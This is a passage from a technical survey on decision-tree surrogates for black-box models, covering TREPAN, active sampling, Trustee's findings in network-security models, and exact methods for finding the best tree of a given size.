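where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The product is the share of all inputs that arrive there and get the wrong output. Suppose that half of all inputs reach one leaf, with 90% agreement, and a tenth reach another, with 60% agreement. The priorities are 0.05 and 0.04, so the program splits the first leaf, although the tree is a much worse guide to the network in the second. It stops splitting a leaf once it is confident that nearly all inputs there get the same output, and it stops altogether when the tree reaches the size limit.

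### Why the order of growth matters under a cap

Most tree-learning programs work depth first, finishing one branch completely before starting on its neighbour. As Craven points out, this does no harm in ordinary learning, because whether to split a node depends only on the examples there. The program eventually reaches every node, so the finished tree is the same in any order.

When the number of splits is capped, their order matters. With a limit of 15, a depth-first program could make the first split and then use the other 14 under one branch, leaving the rest of the inputs, perhaps most of them, in a single unsplit leaf. Best-first growth makes each split where the most disagreement remains. It also produces a series of trees, each with one more split than the last, so a user who decides that 15 splits are too many can go back to the tree with nine.

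Craven tested how much best-first growth helps by comparing TREPAN with a version that completes one whole level at a time. Across six data sets, the two had nearly the same fidelity at each size, and the main benefit of best-first growth was finer control over the size. But the test doesn't show that order is unimportant, because level-by-level growth also spreads its splits around the tree. The test didn't include depth-first growth, the order that suits a size limit worst.

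### TREPAN's results

Craven and Shavlik ran TREPAN on networks for four tasks and limited each tree to 15 splits. The last column gives the size of the trees that C4.5, another greedy program, learned from the true labels. All sizes are averages over several runs.

| Task | Examples | Fidelity | TREPAN splits | Conditions in those splits | C4.5 splits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Heart disease | 303 | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 | 17.5 |
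| Promoters in DNA | 468 | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

The most striking result is in the protein-coding row, where a tree with ten splits agreed with the network on 92.4% of held-out sequences and was slightly more accurate than a C4.5 tree with 155 splits. The m-of-n tests account for some of the difference in size, since the ten splits contain 36 conditions, but 36 is still far fewer than 155.

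A tree with few splits can also have complex tests. In his thesis, Craven raised the cap to 31 splits and the minimum at each node to 10,000 inputs. His promoter trees then averaged 11.7 splits but 105.5 conditions, about nine per split, with a fidelity of 89.1%. Few readers would call such a tree small, even though it has few nodes. However, when he allowed only single-feature tests, much larger promoter trees had lower fidelity than a tree with just one m-of-n split, so the network seems to have learned something like an m-of-n rule.

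Craven also tested whether the queries helped. When TREPAN used only the training examples, labelled by the network, fidelity fell on heart disease, promoters, and a task of placing stress in English words. It hardly changed on votes or on protein-coding DNA, where there were already plenty of examples. On a sixth task, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, fidelity rose without queries, from 89.3% to over 95%. The features in that task depend heavily on one another, and TREPAN, which draws them more or less independently, was querying the networks on combinations that rarely occur in practice. Fidelity was lower still when the program ignored the data and drew all values evenly. How much generated inputs help therefore depends on how well the program models real ones.

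### Active sampling with a Gaussian mixture

Bastani and colleagues use a richer model of the data, a Gaussian mixture fitted to the training inputs. It describes the data as several overlapping clouds, each with a weight, a centre, and a spread along each feature. Features are independent within a cloud, but the clouds together can capture some of the links between features. For example, one cloud might hold older patients with high cholesterol and another younger patients with low cholesterol.

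Their splits are ordinary two-way tests on one feature, so the constraints above a node boil down to a range for each feature, from $s_i$ to $t_i$. To sample inputs inside those ranges, the program first works out how much of each cloud lies there. For cloud $j$, with weight $\phi_j$, let $q_{ji}$ be the share of the cloud's bell curve along feature $i$ that lies between $s_i$ and $t_i$. With $d$ features, the amount is

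$$\phi_j \, q_{j1} \, q_{j2} \cdots q_{jd}.$$ The program picks a cloud with probability proportional to this amount and then draws each feature from that cloud's bell curve, cut off at the ends of the range. If two clouds have equal weight and the node contains 30% of one and 10% of the other, three quarters of the sample comes from the first.

Every input drawn this way reaches the node. An older method, Breiman and Shang's "born-again" trees, draws from the whole distribution and discards the inputs that don't reach the node. If one input in 500 reaches the node, the older method needs about 500,000 draws to get 1,000 usable inputs.

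Bastani and colleagues label the sample with the black box and compute the Gini gain of each possible split, multiplied by the share of all inputs that reach the node. They then split the leaf with the highest weighted gain. Like TREPAN, this method grows the tree best-first, but it ranks leaves differently. If a leaf has many disagreements that no feature can separate, TREPAN gives it high priority and uses a split on it, while the gain rule ranks it low because no split there would achieve much. The gain rule therefore seems better when splits are scarce.

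As the number of samples per node grows, the extracted tree provably converges to the exact greedy tree, which is the tree that greedy growth would produce from unlimited samples. For any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, there is a number of samples per node that makes the two trees agree on at least a fraction $1 - \epsilon$ of inputs, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The proof assumes that no two splits ever tie for best and that the input distribution is smooth and bounded. The theorem doesn't give the number of samples, and it doesn't show how close the greedy tree comes to the black box or to the best tree of its size.

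In practice, convergence was slow. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes model and compared them in pairs, counting how many corresponding nodes had exactly the same feature and threshold. On average, 52% of nodes matched with 2,000 samples per node, and 67% matched with 20,000. For the born-again method, the averages were 22% and 25%. However, trees with different splits can still give much the same outputs.

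### Fidelity against CART, rule lists and decision sets

For classifiers, Bastani and colleagues report fidelity as an F1 score, which combines the share of the tree's positive outputs that the model also labels positive with the share of the model's positive outputs that the tree reproduces. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either share is low. Some of the black boxes were random forests, which are collections of trees that vote.

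| Data | Black box | Active sampling | CART |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | Random forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | Neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | Random forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | Neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

Active sampling did better every time, but often by very little. The gap was largest on the prostate data, which cover only 97 patients, so one would expect extra queries to help most there. A shorter companion paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), limited both kinds of tree to 31 nodes including leaves, or 15 splits. For a random forest that identifies the origin of wines, the scores were 0.938 and 0.890.

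The main paper also compares 31-node trees with two other readable forms, rule lists and decision sets. A rule list is a chain of if-then-else rules in which the first rule that applies gives the output. A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules. The comparison covers the diabetes model and a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, and the trees had substantially higher fidelity on both. The program for decision sets couldn't handle the 384 diabetes features.

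Bastani and colleagues point out that the programs for rule lists and decision sets can't use continuous features unless these are first cut into bins. On the pole-balancing task, binning turned 4 inputs into 28, and they believe the extra inputs made those two programs more likely to overfit. The tree-extraction program could also set its own thresholds. The diabetes rule list was much shorter than the tree, so size may account for some of the difference there. The comparison is good evidence that this extraction program beat those two programs, but weaker evidence that trees are a better form of explanation than rules.

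Even very small trees from this method revealed faults. In the companion paper, a random forest predicted whether breast cancer would come back within 24 months, but the training data wrongly included the time until it came back. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees of 7 nodes (three splits) each. The invalid feature appeared in all ten and was the top split in six.

Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the diabetes tree gave a low risk to those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor in the past year, who may have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. The pattern was present in both the forest and the data. If a hospital used the forest to decide who needs preventive care, it might withdraw that care from the patients who were benefiting from it.

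### Trustee: many trees, then the main branches

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced Trustee, a tool for finding faults in models that classify network traffic. Trustee grows many trees to make fuller use of the existing data. It doesn't generate new inputs, because a made-up packet may be one that no network would carry.

Trustee labels the data set with the black box's outputs and then repeats the following steps, 50 times in the suggested settings. It draws 30% of the examples at random, sets part of them aside, and grows a CART tree on the rest. It then takes the set-aside examples on which the tree and the black box disagree and adds them to the data again with the black box's outputs, so that they appear more often in the data for later trees. After the last repetition, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity and prunes it.

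The program repeats this whole process ten times to produce ten pruned trees. It measures how often each pair of trees gives the same output, then returns the tree that agrees most with the others on average. This guards against an explanation shaped by one unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues turned off this outer loop and ran the program 50 times on one task, most of the trees agreed closely with the rest, but a few agreed only about 80% of the time.

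The pruning step ranks the branches (paths from the root to a leaf) by how many examples each one classifies, and keeps the top *k*. Jacobs and colleagues prefer this to a cap on nodes. They argue that stopping at a maximum size, as TREPAN and the method of Bastani and colleagues do, lowers fidelity and can leave out important rules. Their own test gives this only mild support. On one of their tasks, a cap on the number of leaves did about as well as top-*k* pruning, except at fidelities above roughly 0.9, where pruning was somewhat better. A cap on depth did worse than either.

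### What Trustee found in published models

The first model was a neural network that distinguishes encrypted VPN traffic from other traffic using the first 784 bytes of each session. Its creators had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee extracted a tree with three splits, on bytes 49, 43 and 47, that matched the network's output on every test case. In the data, traffic without a VPN always began with an Ethernet header, while about 90% of the VPN samples had none. Byte 49 therefore held the protocol number in most VPN samples and part of a hardware address in the non-VPN samples, so a model could tell the classes apart without using anything related to VPNs.

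Then Jacobs and colleagues altered those three bytes in the VPN samples to look like ordinary traffic. According to the tree, the network should now have misclassified all of them, but its F1 score stayed at 0.955. The score fell to 0.398, no better than guessing, only when they scrambled the first 128 bytes. The network did rely on a shortcut, as the tree indicated, but it had many such shortcuts and could work without the three in the tree. Perfect fidelity on the test data couldn't reveal this, because all the shortcuts gave the same answer in those data.

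The second model was a random forest that sorts traffic into 13 kinds of attack and a harmless class. One attack, Heartbleed, tricks a server into sending back private data from its memory. Before pruning, the surrogate tree had 899 nodes. With *k* = 3, the top split sent every connection with a very large reply from the server to a leaf for Heartbleed, and two splits on the port number picked out two other attacks. Jacobs and colleagues list a fidelity of 0.99 for this case, but three splits alone can't reach that figure. The training data was balanced across 14 classes, and a tree with three splits has only four leaves, so it can give the right class for at most 4/14 of such data, or 29%. The printed branches cover about a fifth of the examples, and an ellipsis stands in for the branches that cover the rest.

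The pruned tree was still useful because it led Jacobs and colleagues to look at the Heartbleed recordings, where they found that the attacker had never closed the connection between messages. They generated 1,000 new attacks that did close it, and the forest missed all of them. The new attacks still had large replies, so the tree's first split should catch most of them, and the tree and the forest would disagree on almost all of these inputs.

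A third model, nPrintML, takes 4,480 bits of each connection as input and had an F1 score of 0.999 on the same attack data. With *k* = 4, the surrogate's top splits tested bits of the "time to live" field, a counter whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system. The attacks in the data came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so this counter revealed which connections were attacks. On traffic from a real campus network, the model's average F1 score was 0.282, and it detected none of the denial-of-service attacks.

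In all three cases, the tree helped identify what to test, and a new experiment on the model provided the conclusive evidence. The trees ranged from 3 splits to several hundred, so high fidelity in a published table is weak evidence that the part of the tree that fits on the page also matches the model closely.

### Queries that recover a tree exactly

If the black box is itself a tree or a forest, queries can sometimes recover it completely. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) studies this as an attack in which someone copies a commercial model by querying it. The attack, TRA, uses counterfactuals, which are inputs close to a given input that get a different output. A service that returns counterfactuals reveals more than a plain black box, since each one shows where the output changes.

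On income and reoffending data, TRA had higher fidelity than competing attacks for any given number of queries, and it reached perfect fidelity orders of magnitude sooner. Unlike the methods above, it can also certify that the copy matches the original on every possible input. When TRA copied a large forest, the result was sometimes a more compact single tree, because the forest's trees repeated one another.

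TRA has no node budget, however, so the copy is as large as the original's behaviour requires. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a result by Vidal and Schiffer (2020) that any random forest can be turned into the smallest single tree that behaves identically, but that tree also has no size limit. The conversion requires full knowledge of the forest, and even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a given forest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. For a black box of unknown type, no finite number of queries can certify a match over a continuous range of inputs, because the model could give any output at untested points.

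## How can the best tree of a given size be found?

Greedy growth never revises a split, so only later splits can make up for a poor early one. A tree limited to three or five splits may have none left to do this.

### How greedy growth can waste the budget

Suppose a black-box model has three inputs, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each of which is 0 or 1. It ignores $x_3$ and outputs the exclusive-or of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The sample has 200 points, 50 for each combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$. In each group of 50, $x_3$ agrees with the output on 30 points, or 60%.

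A split on $x_1$ alone has a Gini gain of zero, because the model outputs 1 for 50 of the 100 inputs with $x_1 = 1$ and for 50 of the 100 with $x_1 = 0$. A split on $x_2$ also has a gain of zero. A split on $x_3$ produces two branches, each with a 60–40 mix of outputs, which lowers the impurity from 0.50 to 0.48. Greedy growth therefore puts $x_3$ at the top, and the tree matches the model on 120 of the 200 inputs.

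The branch $x_3 = 1$ contains 100 inputs, and the model outputs 1 for 60 of them. Splitting these on $x_1$ gives two groups of 50, each with 30 ones, so the gain is again zero. A program that requires a positive gain stops here, at 60% fidelity. One that continues might split this branch on $x_1$, which still leaves 120 matches. Its last split, on $x_2$ below $x_1 = 0$, then gets all 50 inputs in that group right instead of 30, which brings the total to 140 matches, or 70%.

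The best tree with three splits has $x_1$ at the top and $x_2$ in both branches, and it matches the model on all 200 inputs.

| Splits allowed | Greedy tree | Best tree |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 70% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

Growing a larger tree and pruning it doesn't help here. The greedy tree with seven splits is perfect, but it still has $x_3$ at the top, and pruning the tree to three splits gives 70% again.

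The example is contrived, but worse ones exist. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, prove that for every depth limit there are data on which a greedily grown tree classifies barely more than half the cases correctly, while another tree within the same limit classifies almost all of them correctly.

### What the hardness result does and doesn't rule out

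The obvious alternative is to search all the trees within the budget. The standard objection is a 1976 theorem by Hyafil and Rivest, often quoted as "finding the best decision tree is NP-hard". *MurTree* (Demirović, Lukina and colleagues, 2020) notes that the proof is about finding a tree that classifies every example correctly with the fewest tests on average, but that it adapts easily to maximising accuracy under a limit on depth.

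The theorem makes it unlikely that any method is fast on all cases when the permitted size can grow with the problem. A small fixed budget is a different matter. With two-way splits, the number of tree shapes with exactly B splits is the Catalan number

$$C_B = \frac{1}{B+1}\binom{2B}{B},$$

and each split can use any of $F$ features. The labels need no search, since each leaf takes the model's most common output. That leaves $C_B F^B$ trees to compare. For 100 features:

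| Splits | Shapes | Trees |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 million |
| 5 | 42 | 420 billion |
| 7 | 429 | 4.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 15 | 9,694,845 | 9.7 × 10³⁶ |

For any fixed number of splits B, this is a polynomial in the number of features, so the problem isn't NP-hard in that case unless P = NP. A computer can try every three-split tree. But the polynomial's exponent is B, so doubling the number of features multiplies the work by 8 for three splits and by 32,768 for fifteen. Doubling the sample size only doubles the work. Brute force becomes impractical well before fifteen splits, and the methods below are meant to raise that limit.

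### Solving the problem from its parts

The top split divides the inputs into two groups, and what the tree does with one group has no effect on the other. One can therefore find the best subtree for each group separately and add up their errors. The groups are linked only by the limit on the number of splits, because a split used for one isn't available to the other.

Write $\mathrm{err}(S, n)$ for the smallest number of disagreements with the model that a tree with at most $n$ splits can have on a set of inputs $S$. With no splits, the tree is a leaf, and it disagrees with every input in $S$ that doesn't get the most common output. Otherwise,

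$$\mathrm{err}(S, n) = \min_{j}\ \min_{0 \le i \le n-1} \big[\, \mathrm{err}(S_{j=1},\, i) + \mathrm{err}(S_{j=0},\, n-1-i) \,\big],$$

where $S_{j=1}$ and $S_{j=0}$ are the inputs that pass and fail the test on feature $j$. The outer minimum tries every feature at the top. The inner one tries every way to share the remaining $n - 1$ splits between the two sides. This is the recurrence that Demirović and colleagues use, except that theirs also carries a limit on depth.

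Here is a tiny made-up sample from a runway monitor:

| Near the centreline | Morning | Clear sky | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no alert |
| yes | yes | no | alert |
| yes | no | yes | no alert |
| yes | no | no | alert |
| no | yes | yes | no alert |
| no | yes | no | no alert |
| no | no | yes | alert |
| no | no | no | alert |

Let the budget be three splits, so that two remain after the top one. For each possible top feature, the recurrence needs the least error on each side with zero, one and two splits:

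| Top split | Side | 0 splits | 1 split | 2 splits |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Near | yes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Near | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Morning | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Morning | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clear sky | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clear sky | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With "morning" at the top, giving both remaining splits to one side leaves 0 + 1 = 1 error, while giving one to each side leaves 1 + 1 = 2. The totals are the same with "clear sky" at the top. With "near" at the top, giving both splits to one side leaves 0 + 2 = 2 errors, but giving one to each side leaves none. The best tree therefore splits on position first, then on the sky if the plane is near the centreline and on the time if it isn't. Greedy growth would never start with the position split, because half of the outputs on each side of it are alerts and so its gain is zero.

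MurTree, the program that Demirović and colleagues describe, handles only two-way splits. The recurrence extends to features with more branches, but dividing the remaining splits among those branches takes more work. For example, there are 126 ways to divide four remaining splits among the six branches of a split on cloud type. A program can avoid listing them all by adding one branch at a time and recording the lowest total error for each number of splits used so far. Most optimal-tree programs instead turn a multi-way feature into several yes-or-no features, which changes how splits count toward the size limit. The runway tree has two splits in its original form and three after the conversion.

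### Caching, bounds and trees of depth two

If applied naively, the recurrence solves the same problems repeatedly. The inputs near the centreline and not in the morning are the same whether the tree tests position or time first. The $k$ tests on a path have $k!$ possible orders, all leading to the same set of inputs. A program can avoid the repeated work by storing each solution and reusing it. Nijssen and Fromont introduced this kind of cache in 2007 in the program DL8.

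One can index the cache by the tests on the path or by the set of inputs that they leave. Indexing by the set takes more memory, but it lets the search reuse a result when different tests leave the same inputs. On a data set of radar signals from the ionosphere, indexing by the set instead of the tests cut MurTree's cache from 170,000 entries to 54,000 and its running time from 250 seconds to 132.

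Bounds let the program skip problems. Suppose the best tree so far has 20 errors, and a new feature at the top gives a best left subtree with 15. The right subtree must then have at most 4 errors for the new tree to win. DL8.5, which Aglin, Nijssen and Schaus published in 2020, passes this limit down to the search on the right. If the search finds no such subtree, DL8.5 stores 5 as a lower bound on the right side's errors for later use.

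MurTree adds a bound based on similarity. Let $S_{\text{old}}$ be a set that the program has already solved and $S_{\text{new}}$ one that it hasn't. Removing an input from a set can save at most one error, and adding an input can't reduce the number of errors. Therefore

$$\mathrm{err}(S_{\text{new}}, n) \ge \mathrm{err}(S_{\text{old}}, n) - |S_{\text{old}} \setminus S_{\text{new}}|.$$

If any tree of a given size makes at least 12 errors on the old set, and the new set contains all but 4 of the old inputs, then any tree of that size makes at least 8 errors on the new set, whatever other inputs it contains.

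The largest savings come at the bottom of the tree, where the search spends most of its time. For every subtree of depth two, MurTree uses counts instead of the recurrence. It goes through the inputs once and counts, for each output, how many have each feature and each pair of features. The other counts follow by subtraction. If 100 inputs get an alert, and 40 of them are near the centreline, 50 are in the morning and 15 are both, then 100 − 40 − 50 + 15 = 25 are neither. The program can work out the errors of any depth-two tree from these counts without looking at the data again. The two lower splits don't affect each other, so for 100 features it needs to check only about 10,000 pairs instead of a million triples.

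Demirović and colleagues timed MurTree and DL8.5 on the same problems. On 768 diabetes records with 112 yes-or-no features, DL8.5 took 421 seconds to find the best tree of depth four, and MurTree took 2. At depth five, DL8.5 hit the ten-minute time limit, and MurTree took 83 seconds. MurTree also accepts a limit on the number of splits, which DL8.5 doesn't, so MurTree can directly find the best tree within a node budget. On 1,000 German credit records, it took 3 seconds to find the best tree for every budget from 1 to 15 splits with a maximum depth of four, and 160 seconds for every budget up to 31 splits with a maximum depth of five.

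STreeD (2023) belongs to the same family and can optimise other objectives as well as accuracy. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) gives rough running times for it on synthetic data. With 100 features, STreeD finds the best tree of depth four in seconds for 100,000 inputs and in minutes for a million. With 300 features and 100,000 inputs, depth three takes minutes and depth four takes more than two hours.

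### Charging for leaves

Programs that charge for size can use the charge itself to cut down the search. OSDT (2019) and its successor GOSDT (2020) look for the tree with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of inputs it gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}.$$

The best tree can be found with branch and bound, a method that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the loss for every unsolved part of the data. Babbar and colleagues explain that the starting upper bound comes from making the part a leaf, which gives a loss of λ plus the share of errors there. Splitting the part creates at least two leaves, so the loss is then at least 2λ. If the share of errors is less than λ, splitting can't lower the loss, and the program makes the part a leaf without any search. With λ = 0.02 and 1,000 inputs, it never splits a part with fewer than 20 errors.

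The bounds tighten as the search goes on. Once they show that the two sides of a split on position have a combined loss of at most 0.11, and that the two sides of a split on clouds have a combined loss of at least 0.12, the program can rule out clouds as the top feature without finding the best tree that starts with that split.

The charge also limits the size of the tree. If a single leaf is wrong on 40% of inputs, its error plus its charge is 0.40 + λ, and any tree with more than 1 + 0.40/λ leaves has a higher total. With λ = 0.02, no tree with more than 21 leaves can be the best. A smaller λ lets the program rule out fewer trees. Demirović and colleagues ran GOSDT on 68 data sets with its default charge of 0.01, and it failed to finish within ten minutes on 65% of them.

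When the search does finish, its result is also the best tree for its own size. If it returns a tree with five splits, no tree with five splits or fewer can match the model on more of the sample, since that tree would have had a lower objective. But it is tricky to choose λ to get a tree of a given size. In the experiments with GOSDT, Lin and colleagues set λ to 1/n to get trees with at most n leaves, and van der Linden and colleagues point out that this penalty is too high. With n = 8, a perfect tree with eight leaves has an objective of 8 × 1/8 = 1. A single leaf that is wrong half the time has a lower objective, 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, so the search rejects the perfect tree.

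### Handing the problem to a general solver

Another approach is to write the search as a set of equations and inequalities and give it to an integer-programming solver, a general program for problems whose unknowns must be whole numbers. A simple version for yes-or-no features starts from a complete tree with empty places for splits. The unknowns are all 0 or 1:

- $a_{tj}$ is 1 if place $t$ tests feature $j$.
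- $c_{\ell y}$ is 1 if leaf $\ell$ outputs $y$.
- $z_{x\ell}$ is 1 if input $x$ reaches leaf $\ell$ and gets the model's output $f(x)$ there.

The solver maximises the sum of all the $z_{x\ell}$, which is the number of matches, subject to

$$\sum_j a_{tj} \le 1, \qquad \sum_{t,j} a_{tj} \le B, \qquad \sum_y c_{\ell y} = 1, \qquad \sum_\ell z_{x\ell} \le 1, \qquad z_{x\ell} \le c_{\ell, f(x)}.$$

More constraints make each input follow its path through the tree. If leaf $\ell$ lies on the "yes" side of place $t$, then $z_{x\ell}$ can't exceed the sum of $a_{tj}$ over the features that $x$ has. If it lies on the "no" side, $z_{x\ell}$ can't exceed 1 minus that sum. A place with no feature sends every input to the "no" side, so it has no effect and uses none of the budget.

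This approach makes it easy to add a requirement, such as "use at most two medical tests", because it takes only one more line. But it needs an unknown for every pair of input and leaf, so a sample of 1,000 inputs and a tree of depth three already require 8,000 unknowns. Van der Linden and colleagues report that Bertsimas and Dunn, who revived this approach in 2017, had to restrict their synthetic tests to 100 inputs, or to trees of depth two with up to 1,600 inputs. On larger problems their program didn't reach a proven optimum.

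Satisfiability solvers, which look for an assignment of true and false that makes a logical formula true, have similar limits. In 2018 Narodytska and colleagues used one to find the smallest tree that makes no errors. This was infeasible on full data sets, so they ran it on samples of 5% to 20%. Demirović and colleagues found perfect trees for the same samples within seconds. A tree limited to five splits usually makes some errors, so finding the best one calls for maximum satisfiability, a variant in which the solver satisfies as many conditions as it can. Hu and colleagues applied it to trees in 2020.

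Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025), in *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction*, ran into the same limit with a different kind of surrogate. They divide a map into connected regions so that a black box's predictions vary as little as possible within each. An integer program can find the exact optimum, but the computation becomes impractical as the number of points grows. They therefore merge nearby points first and prove a bound on how much this can worsen the result. Unlike the tree experiments above, they use a model's predictions as labels, but they note that the conditions under which merged points stay together in the best solution are too restrictive for decision trees.

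### What the black box adds to the search

Exact methods work on a model's outputs just as they do on true labels, but having a model to question changes the problem.

The user can make the sample as large as they like by querying the black box, and the exact methods can handle large samples. MurTree's running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, and depends far more on the number of features and the depth. Often it grows more slowly than that, because inputs with the same answers to every test can share a row that records a count for each output. The finer features of the runway monitor distinguish only 72 kinds of input, so a million queries shrink to at most 72 rows without any loss. With 100 yes-or-no features, nearly every query might need its own row, which would eliminate the saving.

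A model can also help choose the tests. A numeric input has a possible threshold between every two neighbouring values in the sample, so 20 inputs with 10,000 distinct values each give about 200,000 possible top splits. In 2022 McTavish and colleagues introduced threshold guessing, which takes the thresholds from a reference ensemble, a large collection of trees trained on the same data. Babbar and colleagues use it in their experiments and say it gives up optimality over all possible thresholds but keeps guarantees relative to the ensemble. For a surrogate, one would train the ensemble on the black box's outputs.

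One can also find a threshold by querying the model. If the monitor raises no alert for a plane that starts 1 m from the centreline but raises one at 2.5 m, with everything else equal, one can query the midpoint and keep halving the interval. Ten queries locate a point where the output changes to within 1.5 mm. The threshold may be different at another time of day, though, so the tree search still has to select which thresholds are worth using.

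McTavish and colleagues guess bounds as well as thresholds. A natural guess is that a small tree will make at least as many errors on any part of the data as a large reference model does. This lets the search discard more candidates, but if the guess is wrong, the search may discard the best tree, so the result no longer comes with a proof of optimality. The black box is useless as the reference here because it makes no errors in predicting its own outputs, so the bound would always be zero. The user needs a reference model that is simpler than the black box but more flexible than the tree.

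### Looking ahead only near the top

Babbar and colleagues offer a compromise between greedy and exact search. They collected large sets of near-optimal trees and counted how many splits at each level greedy growth would have chosen. Greedy choices were more common near the leaves than near the top. Their program, SPLIT, therefore tries all combinations of splits down to a chosen lookahead depth and completes each candidate greedily. It then picks the best candidate and replaces its greedy lower parts with optimal subtrees.

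A faster version, LicketySPLIT, looks only one level ahead. It tries every feature at the top, completes the tree greedily each time, keeps the best top split, and then does the same in each branch. This is enough to solve the exclusive-or example. With $x_1$ at the top, greedy growth finds $x_2$ immediately in both branches and the tree makes no errors, so $x_1$ beats $x_3$. If the model's output were instead 1 whenever an odd number of three features are 1, looking one level ahead would not be enough, because after the top split, none of the right features would give the greedy step any gain.

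LicketySPLIT's running time is proportional to the number of inputs, the square of the number of features, and the square of the depth. For SPLIT at depth five, the time saved over exact search grows roughly with the square of the number of features. GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds to fit a tree that predicts bike rentals in Washington, while SPLIT took about 10 and LicketySPLIT about 1, with nearly the same loss on test data. SPLIT and LicketySPLIT both limit the depth and penalize each leaf, so a user with a hard limit on splits has to adjust the penalty until the tree is within that limit.

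### Exact search on continuous features

ConTree searches all the thresholds in the data instead of a short list. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) gives its recurrence, which has the same form as the one above. It takes the minimum over features and thresholds, and uses a depth limit in place of the budget.

This is feasible because neighbouring thresholds give similar trees. By the similarity argument, moving a threshold so that $k$ inputs change sides can reduce the total number of errors by at most $k$. If the best subtrees for one threshold leave 30 errors and the program already has a tree with 20, it can skip every threshold for which ten inputs or fewer change sides. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (2025), which introduced ConTree, reports that ConTree's pruning rules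 remove 99.6% of the recursive calls on average.

On new data, ConTree's trees of depth three were 5% more accurate than CART's, but only 0.7% more accurate than optimal trees that used a coarse list of thresholds. Most of the improvement over CART therefore came from searching for the optimal tree rather than from considering every threshold. ConTree does not yet support a limit on the number of splits. It also has no rule for trying promising splits first, so stopping it early may leave a poor tree.

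### Training all the splits together

Gradient descent adjusts a model's numbers a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the error, so it doesn't need to list trees. Ordinary trees don't allow this, because a small change to a threshold usually sends every input down the same branch as before, so the error doesn't change and there is no direction to follow. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) addresses this with a straight-through operator. The tree makes predictions with hard yes-or-no splits, each on one feature, but the training program treats the splits as smooth when it works out how to adjust the numbers.

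The method can thus adjust the top split to suit the lower ones, which greedy growth can't. It also works where people already train models, including policies, by gradient descent. But it doesn't prove that the resulting tree is the best of its size, or measure how far from the best it might be. Published comparisons also need care. Van der Linden and colleagues list a 2024 paper by Marton and colleagues among those that ran optimal trees without tuning their size, which makes optimal trees look worse than they are.

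### How much better are optimal trees?

The largest comparison so far is the one by van der Linden and colleagues, on 109 real data sets with two classes. They turned the features into yes-or-no tests, using ten thresholds for each numeric feature, and tuned the size of both kinds of tree. At the same depth limit, the optimal trees were more accurate on new data than CART's:

| Depth limit | Average advantage of optimal trees |
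|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |

These averages are modest, but Demirović and colleagues found gaps of up to 10 points on some data sets, as cited by Babbar and colleagues. With no limit on depth, CART was marginally more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. So the advantage of optimal trees is their accuracy at a given size, which is what matters to someone who wants to read the tree.

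Two of the other findings apply directly to surrogates. Optimal trees were more accurate on new data when the search maximised accuracy itself than when it minimised Gini impurity. Impurity is useful only for growing trees greedily, so an exact search for a surrogate should maximise agreement with the black box and nothing else. The gap between optimal and greedy trees also did not close as the data grew. On a set of electricity prices, an optimal tree with 8 leaves and a CART tree with more than 100 had similar accuracy at 10,000 examples. With a depth limit, CART eventually stopped improving, because it kept making the same greedy choices with more data. Sending the black box more queries therefore won't fix a greedy tree that starts with the wrong split.

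All of these figures for real data, like those for MurTree, SPLIT and ConTree, come from tests against true labels. They measure accuracy, and the gap in fidelity to a black box might be larger or smaller. Van der Linden and colleagues came closest to testing surrogates when they labelled synthetic inputs with a randomly generated tree of depth three, without noise, so that the labels were the outputs of a known model. With 1,000 or more inputs, the optimal search reproduced this model perfectly with 8 leaves. CART also reached 100%, but needed 11 leaves. When they limited its depth, it levelled off at 98%, and even a limit of four wasn't enough to recover the true tree.

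A real black box is rarely equivalent to a small tree. When van der Linden and colleagues labelled the inputs with a weighted sum of the features instead of a small tree, neither CART nor the optimal trees could reproduce the model in a few splits. CART without a size limit came closer than the optimal trees, but its trees were much larger. At equal depth, the optimal trees were again more accurate.

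## How can the whole trade-off between size and fidelity be computed?

A user who sets the size limit first must do so without knowing how much fidelity an extra split would add. With a limit of five splits, the user gets one tree and cannot tell from it whether two splits would have done almost as well. The alternative is to compute the best tree of each size and then choose among them.

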